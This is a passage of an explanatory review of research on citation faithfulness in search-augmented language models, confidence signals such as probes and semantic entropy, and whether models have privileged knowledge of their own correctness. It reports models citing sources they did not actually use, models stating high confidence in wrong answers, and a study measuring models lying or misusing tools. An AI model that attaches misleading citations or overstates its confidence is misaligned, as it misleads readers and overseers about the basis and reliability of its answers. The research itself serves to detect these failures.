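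In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three research agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two had about the same rate as the original, and the third was slightly worse. Correct answers earn the full reward whichever passage the agent cites, so this training does not reward more faithful citation.

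Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that these experiments leave another interpretation open. Once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to point to matching text.

### Memory behind a citation

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether the retrieved passages caused the answer. They replaced a number, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. An answer with the false number must have come from the passages, while one that kept the original came from memory.

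Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from the model's memory rather than the passages. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A citation was therefore almost no evidence that the model had used the source.

Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date more often when the false one was further off, in 16.3% of cases when the gap was more than a century, compared with 4.6% when it was 2 to 5 years. Ignoring a page with an absurd date is reasonable, so in some of these cases the only fault is the misleading citation. About a quarter of the answers from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were better, because they gave both the passage's number and the remembered one, with a note that the source seemed wrong.

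An entailment model could not distinguish the two kinds of claim. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models answering from memory and then picking a source that agrees with the answer. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because their edits had removed the original number from every passage. The entailment model apparently failed to detect a contradiction in the text it was judging.

The best detectors compared the model's word probabilities with and without the passages, and averaged an AUROC of 0.79. They worked largely by measuring what the model already knew. Of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any documents, 13.2% came from memory in the main test, compared with 2.9% of those it could not. Most of the known claims still followed the altered passages, so knowing an answer did not mean that the model had relied on that knowledge. Abbas and colleagues conclude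 that the signal is still too inaccurate to act on.

### Citations and readers' trust

Readers may trust citations more than they should. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared answers from models with web search and voted for the one they preferred. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a statistical model of the votes, citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

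Two experiments measured people's trust in answers rather than their votes for them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people saw a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, and trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population, found that links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

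Other readers seem more discerning. On scientific questions, users of *SciArena* (2025) clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim, and the number of citations influenced them less than it influenced users of *Search Arena*. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. The readers' expertise or the kind of question may explain the difference.

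Ding and colleagues also found that participants trusted answers less when they checked the citations. Checking may have revealed problems, but participants may also have been more likely to check answers they already doubted.

### What a citation offers that a confidence score does not

The best argument for citations is that they let a reader check a particular claim. Even if a system is perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is wrong, and the reader can't tell which from the confidence score. A reader who followed Google's link about Yo-Yo Ma would have found his name on the page. A reader who opened the Wikipedia page on the Marley museum would have found two dates, which would at least have been a reason to keep looking.

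This defence doesn't require citations to be faithful. The IEEE's 2010 booklet is good evidence that Sugeno won, whether the model used it or remembered the answer, because the booklet is independent of the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that a passage has no confirmatory power if it agrees with a claim but didn't produce it. But a model that looks for pages that agree with its answer may pass over pages that disagree, so the reader sees a selected part of the evidence.

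The defence holds only if the link works, the page is relevant and a reader is willing to open it. When software must decide by itself whether to show an answer, nobody has followed the links yet, and counting them is a poor substitute for checking them.

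## How well do a model's internal signals predict whether it will be right?

A citation count contains no information about what the model could have answered without searching. Researchers have at least six ways to measure a model's own confidence. They usually test these methods on closed-book answers, so that no search engine affects the result.

### Six measures of confidence

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra computation |
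|---|---|---|---|
| Answer perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | Word probabilities | None |
| Agreement | How often repeated answers mean the same thing | Output only | About ten more answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Stated confidence | The percentage the model gives when asked | Output only | Very little |
| P(True) | The probability it assigns to "true" when asked about its own answer | Word probabilities | One more call |
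| P(IK) | A trained forecast, made before answering, of whether the answer will be right | Model weights | One pass over the question |
| Probe | A similar forecast from the model's internal activations | Activations | Almost none |

Kadavath and colleagues measured P(True) by showing a model a question and the model's own proposed answer, asking whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recording the probability of "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. They improved when the prompt included examples, and again when it also listed five of the model's sampled answers for comparison. The list helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

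To train a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The paper added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label. On new trivia questions, a model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated.

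The forecast carried over unevenly to other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.624 on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and 0.606 on supplying a missing word in a story. Calibration on new tasks was often poor, mostly because the forecasts were too low.

### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one. In the version that needs no word probabilities, *p_g* is the share of answers in group *g*, and

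semantic entropy = −Σ_g p_g ln p_g

Suppose a model answers the Rosenblatt question ten times, with "Sugeno" seven times and "Schmidhuber" three times. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are all the wrong answer, "Schmidhuber". The method therefore misses errors that the model makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

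Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy over word sequences, and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which caused some mistakes, such as treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as a disagreement. All the models in this comparison date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for larger models.

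### How a linear probe works

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A probe looks for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes questions the model will answer correctly from those it won't. Building one takes four steps:

1. Give the model a question and save the activation at the last token, before the model has generated any of its answer.
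2. Let the model answer, grade the answer, and label the saved activation 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. Repeat this for many questions and fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best predict the labels from the activations *h*:

   Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

4. Test the probe on questions that played no part in the training.

The researcher must also choose a layer. Choosing the one that does best on the test questions would make the result look better than it is, so a careful study chooses the layer using only the training questions.

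A simpler method takes the average activation for right answers, μ₁, and for wrong ones, μ₀, and measures how far a new activation lies along the line between them:

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ is the midpoint

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then *w*, the difference between the averages, is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activation (4, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7, which puts it on the side of the right answers. The score can be used to rank questions, but it isn't a probability.

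### A direction learned from trivia

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used this second method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, then tested them on five other datasets without retraining. They also asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

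| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The probe predicted correctness better than stated confidence did for every model on all four sets of factual questions. Stated confidence is easy to beat in small models because they often give nearly the same number whatever the question. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence did better than the probe on simple sums, with an AUROC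 of 0.913 compared with 0.835.

The probes performed close to chance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent success at recalling facts differently from success at mathematical reasoning. The P(IK) forecasts from 2022 also transferred badly from trivia to GSM8K, though they transferred well to arithmetic. These are failures of transfer, and probes trained on mathematics can do much better.

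Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for a specific answer. The probe gave these questions lower scores than the questions the models attempted and got wrong. The low scores come partly from the training, since the researchers had labelled "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but that alone wouldn't place these questions below the other failures. The probe's mistakes also look like ordinary overconfidence. Mistral 7B said that A. A. Milne was born in 1892, ten years too late, and the probe gave this answer one of the highest scores.

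A cutoff chosen on trivia did not always work on other kinds of questions, even when the probe still ranked answers well. For questions about cities, the probe on Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840, but with the trivia cutoff it classified only 50% of the answers correctly. A probe trained on questions about cities classified 77% correctly. Builders who set a cutoff on similarity scores face the same problem when they change their document collection.

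### Probes for computer code

Code is convenient for this research because software can check whether a program works. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, which solved 40% on the first attempt. A logistic-regression probe on the activation at the end of the prompt predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.881.

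Harder tasks often have longer descriptions, so the probe might have detected only length. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then used linear regression to remove the part of each of the activation's 2,560 values that prompt length explained. A probe trained on the remainder still reached an AUROC of 0.842.

Length is a weak baseline, however. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on the same programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and included a baseline that uses only the words in the prompt. That baseline reached AUROCs as high as 0.86, compared with 0.91 for the best probe. Much of a probe's success on code may therefore come from features of the task that are visible in the prompt. Di Cicco's study also covers only one small model, and its margin of error of 0.008 comes from repeated random splits of the same 444 tasks,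 so the uncertainty about new tasks is larger.

The activations added more in probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on mathematics rather than trivia. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy answers, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the word baseline.

### Probing during the reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so more is still undecided when they finish processing the question. In tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, increased its accuracy on maths problems from 86.6% to 92.0% but reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information was still present but harder to extract.

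One remedy is to take the activation later. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the chains of thought of six open reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a model often starts a new approach. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the provisional answer from each part and graded it. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the grade from the activation at the end of that part. The best version of the network was often a linear probe.

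On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.03. The researchers also used the probe to stop the model early, by accepting the first provisional answer that scored above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.85, the model generated about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the full reasoning. With a cutoff of 0.9, it generated 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy was unchanged.

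Some of this information was available before the provisional answer appeared. A tenth of the way through a part, the probe's accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%. But about 77% of this model's provisional answers to MATH problems were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have scored nearly as well as the peak. The AUROC is better evidence because always making the same prediction does not raise it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also reports an early signal. Its probe reached an AUROC of 0.787 after the first reasoning step, 98% of its AUROC with the whole chain. The difficulty of the question may explain much of what early probes find.

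Probes again transferred unevenly. Those trained on GSM8K and MATH each worked well on the other's dataset, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.83, but reached only 0.56 and 0.63 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH still ranked answers fairly well on AIME, a harder mathematics competition (AUROC 0.76), but its calibration error rose to 0.28.

### Better calibration, but weak at choosing between answers

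Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared probes with stated confidence in two open reasoning models on factual questions. They took the activation after the model had finished reasoning but before it gave its answer. The probe had learned only from TriviaQA. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Questions | Model's accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
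|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA (corrected version) | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model was heavily overconfident, especially on hard questions. When asked which city was the first in Britain to be a European City of Culture, it answered York with 85% confidence, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York 66.5%, which is lower but still much too high to serve as a warning.

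The probe's low ECE on SimpleQA is weak evidence that it can predict correctness. The model was right only 6.6% of the time, so predicting zero for every answer would have given an ECE of 0.066, slightly better than the probe's. Ranking correct answers above incorrect ones is a harder test on such questions, and the probe for the other model, Ministral-3-8B, had an AUROC of only 0.628.

On Natural Questions, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.705 for stated confidence. In tests by Tian and colleagues on the same dataset, the top retrieval score had an AUROC of roughly 0.59 to 0.64. The comparison is loose because those tests used an older, smaller model with documents in its prompt, whereas Qwen answered from memory.

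A probe can also have a good overall AUROC but struggle to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen. The probe mostly distinguished questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score therefore worked about as well as choosing the most common answer, and both methods often failed to pick a correct answer when the samples included one.

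Probes don't always rank answers better than stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that predicts the outcomes of news events. The AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the model's stated probability. The probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

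### Stated confidence in the models of 2026

Customers who can't see a model's internals can still ask it how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words from famous books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

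They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing among four options with an honest 25% gives

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for first place with a Brier score of 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences do not come from calibration alone.

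More reasoning does not reliably help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after solving a problem. The timing made little difference on trivia, but on logic problems Claude's calibration was substantially worse afterwards.

Some of the newest models are well calibrated on some tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 language models on classifying texts. Claude Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Sonnet 5 (0.075) had the lowest median calibration errors, and the other 16 models all had errors above 0.157. Calibration is worse on short factual questions, where *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that models from several families consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers.

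A September 2026 audit is closer to the situation of a retrieval system. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six commercial models tools to search a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered 41 questions three times, including once with only the necessary documents in the folder and once with many irrelevant ones added. The table shows the answers that the models rated at 90% confidence or higher.

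| Model and folder | Answers | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, necessary documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, all documents | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5, necessary documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, all documents | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer the same high confidence, so its confidence was little help in spotting errors. Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its actual accuracy, though not at every level. It gave 46 answers a confidence in the eighties, and only about 65% of them were right.

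The grading somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but this fell to about 50% after provisional corrections to the grading. The figures for individual models are imprecise because there were only 41 distinct questions.

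### Using a probe in a system with search

Training a probe takes little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 graded trivia answers, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. But the answers must come from the model being probed, and the questions should resemble the ones users will ask. A company whose users ask about its own contracts would have to write new questions and grade the model's answers to them.

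The need for activations is harder to avoid. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence values in Qwen's sampled answers with the probe's scores, then trained a model on those answers to state better-calibrated numbers itself. On the three datasets other than TriviaQA, the average calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113. A customer with text-only access could benefit from such training, but only the provider or someone with the model's weights could carry it out.

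A probe that takes only the question as input also measures the model without its search engine. If a user asks who won the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the probe's score is the same whether the search then returns the 2010 booklet or the 2011 one. The model may answer correctly despite a low score if the search returns a good document, and it may abandon a correct answer despite a high score if it processes a misleading page.

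Lin and colleagues argue that tools and changing environments add uncertainty that examining the model alone cannot measure. Asking the model for its confidence after it has used the tools may not solve this. In their experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

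## Do these signals reflect the model itself or only the difficulty of the question?

A probe that takes only the question as input can succeed in two ways. It may detect whether this particular model has learned the answer, or it may recognise a question that most models get wrong. For example, a question about who won an engineering award in 2010 is obscure enough that anyone could predict, without examining a given model, that it will probably answer incorrectly. That prediction can't identify which models would correctly name Michio Sugeno.

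*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes difficulty, which describes a problem relative to a population of answerers, from confidence, which belongs to one model and its answer.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for people's ability to know their own states of mind in a way that an observer can't fully match. By analogy, a language model has privileged self-knowledge if its internal states contain information about its own correctness that nobody could get from the question or from another model.

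Researchers test this by checking whether a second model, or an embedding of the question, predicts the first model's success as well as the first model's own signal does. If so, the signal may not reflect the first model's knowledge of itself. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimates how much of a forecast's accuracy comes from cues in the question. After controlling for these cues, it finds that the model's own awareness contributes substantially less than earlier work had reported.

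### Forecasting another model's mistakes

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict both their own mistakes and each other's. The two models have the same number of layers and the same activation size, which makes the comparison fairer. Each answered questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and a judge model marked the replies using the answer key. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of both models to estimate the probability that a reply was correct. One version of the predictor received only the question, and the other also received the reply. The table gives the predictors' AUROCs.

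| Predictor | Whose replies | Question only | Question and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the predictors saw the reply, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether either model's replies were correct, and its lead was wide on Llama's own replies. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. It got 83.5% of MMLU right, compared with 78.3% for Llama, so it could more often recognise a wrong reply. Without the reply, this knowledge helps little, and the two predictors performed much more similarly. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

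Accuracy is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. Given only the question, Qwen predicted whether Llama would answer correctly with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama predicted its own success with 77.6%. But Llama is right about 78% of the time, so always predicting "correct" would have done as well. On AUROC, the models averaged 0.755 when predicting their own success and 0.743 when predicting each other's. With about 3,500 test questions, this gap could be noise, but the models may also be slightly better at predicting their own success.

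Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B predicted the success of each of the other four better than that model predicted its own. Gemma3-4B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.587, lower than its AUROC for any of the other models.

### Questions on which models disagree

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and this overlap could hide privileged self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) designed a test to remove the overlap. They trained each probe to predict whether one model answered correctly, but varied which model supplied the probe's input. A self-probe used the activations of the model that answered. Other probes used the activations of a different language model processing the same question, or the output of the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The answering models were Gemma-2-9B,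 Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the questions came from three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

Self-probes had no clear advantage on the full test sets. They did slightly better than the embedding probes on factual questions and no better in mathematics. Only Gemma's self-probe outperformed probes on other language models on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so this lead may only mean that Gemma represents questions more fully.

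On factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. If Gemma and Llama match on 80 questions out of 100, someone who knew only Gemma's results and predicted the same ones for Llama would be right on those 80 questions and wrong on the other 20. Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other was wrong, because another model's success on those questions is no substitute for information about the model that answered.

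The researchers trained the probes on the full range of questions and tested them on those where exactly one of Llama and Gemma was right. If they had trained only on these disagreements, a probe on Gemma's activations could have learned to detect Gemma's failures and predict the opposite for Llama. It would then appear to predict Llama's success without any information about Llama.

The table shows how much higher the self-probe's AUROC was than that of the best probe on another language model. The figures come from an extended comparison that also includes a larger model, Qwen-3-32B.

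| Model that answered | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

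On disagreements about facts, the self-probe did better for every model in the table, and all eight differences are statistically significant. Results on the third factual dataset, Mintaka, were less consistent, and the self-probe had no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what each model has memorised, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which any model can represent. The layer-by-layer results fit this explanation, since the factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way through the network, where earlier research had located the recall of facts.

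The self-probe's advantage is real but very small. Ashuach and colleagues report that it closes about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect one, which would raise an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.525. Their figures imply that self-probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on disagreements about facts, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on the full factual sets. An outside probe can therefore provide most of what makes self-probes useful.

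Even this small lead may overstate the private information. Where the two models disagree, anything a probe has learned about Gemma's own success is misleading about Llama. This puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, which may account for some of the self-probe's lead. But the disadvantage can arise only if Gemma's activations contain private information about Gemma, so a consistent lead still suggests that some models have privileged self-knowledge.

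In a further experiment on the public part of the signal, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. On the factual datasets, probes kept 54% to 75% of their performance above chance, so familiarity with the subject accounts for much of their success. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, performance fell to chance.

### False answers that look like recall

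A signal may be specific to one model and still reveal little about whether that model's answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. For example, a model's training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. This association can produce both the true statement that he studied in Chicago and the false one that he was born there.

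To separate such errors from plain guesses, Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predicted words changed. A large change means the completion depended on what the model associates with that name. They classed a wrong answer as an "associated" hallucination if its change was larger than the average for correct answers, as it was for 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers. The other 7,381 were "unassociated", as when a model with no knowledge of a person names a random birthplace.

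A probe on the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability of the answer's first words did no better than chance on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.49. The number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, which requires no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated errors and 0.48 for associated ones. Detecting a plain guess therefore requires little knowledge of the model, because models mostly guess about obscure subjects.

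Associated errors are more common for popular subjects, where users are least likely to expect them. For the most popular subjects, 52% of the answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so almost three in ten errors were of the kind that probes struggle to detect. Training the model to refuse had a similar limit. The model refused 82% of new unassociated errors after training on that kind, but only 33% of new associated errors after training on those.

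Some of this resemblance is inevitable because Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their similarity to correct answers on one internal measurement. They acknowledge this and show that the two groups are similar on other measurements too. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the activations contain some information about truth, or about something related to it. The study covers short factual completions by two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

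These results and *Masked by Consensus* suggest that the private part of the signal mostly concerns recall. Whether Llama strongly associates two names depends on Llama's training, so another model's activations may not reveal it. But a model can have information about how strongly it associates two names and still be wrong about Obama's birthplace.

### Holding the question constant

Comparing two answers to the same question removes difficulty as an explanation. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this on invented logic puzzles with Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its 48 layers four times per token. A probe used the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded cases where the model had already stated an answer.

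The probe, which reads the model's activations, predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the words generated so far. Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 harder puzzles and added simple facts about each puzzle to the comparison, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. Together, these facts and the word probabilities reached 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 from the activations. Combining everything gave 0.734, but the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero. This baseline is a scientific control rather than a practical alternative, because one of the added facts was the correct option, which a builder wouldn't know for a new question.

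Difficulty was only part of the explanation, though. Kirin compared 73 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of the pairs. But language models that Kirin trained to predict correctness from the text alone also did well, and the better one chose the right answer in 72% of the pairs. Wrong answers tended to come sooner, and the probe did no better than chance when the wrong answer didn't come first. The probe may therefore have detected the model reaching an answer too quickly, which was also apparent from its text. On school maths problems, the same comparison gave 53%, which is too close to chance to establish anything.

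Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give another reason to include an outside model in the comparison. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, and a probe on a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, reached 0.990 on the same prompts. The information was about the logic of the prompt, and any capable model could extract it, so the first probe's score need not reflect the small model's knowledge of its own errors. When a model wrote a full answer, as in ordinary text generation, ten visible features of that answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

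### What models report about themselves

Probes measure a model from outside. If models had useful access to their own states, they might also be able to report on themselves better than others could.

Stated confidence gives limited support for the idea that these signals reflect the model itself. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, they were slightly more confident about facts they had known beforehand, but this explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had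 proposed them and as high as 60% when the model had.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-reports about behaviour more broadly. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, misusing a tool or lying. They then showed each model the exact test items and asked it to predict its own rates. As a control, they asked the same model about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between the forecasts and the model's measured behaviour. The last column covers one of the nine evaluations, which measured each model's accuracy on exam questions in each subject.

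| Basis of the forecast | All nine evaluations | Correct answers by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model's report about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model's report about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, averaged | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The comparison with other models' averaged reports is less fair, because averaging removes noise that a single report contains. But even without averaging, a model's reports fitted its own behaviour only slightly better (a correlation of 0.27) than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.25). The three frontier models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, had no detectable advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Models did forecast less harmful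 behaviour and more correct answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

The last column is the most relevant to retrieval systems. Models mostly do worse on the same exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so even perfect self-knowledge would have added little to knowing which subjects are generally hard.

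Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion by testing explanations. A model decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model must then predict what the first will decide for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

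gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The original model's explanation was more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any good explanation, and a small part from having the model's own. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion.

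Mayne and colleagues interpret the small advantage as privileged self-knowledge. Part of it could come from reasoning models having access to their own reasoning text, but Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text, also had an advantage of 1.7 points.

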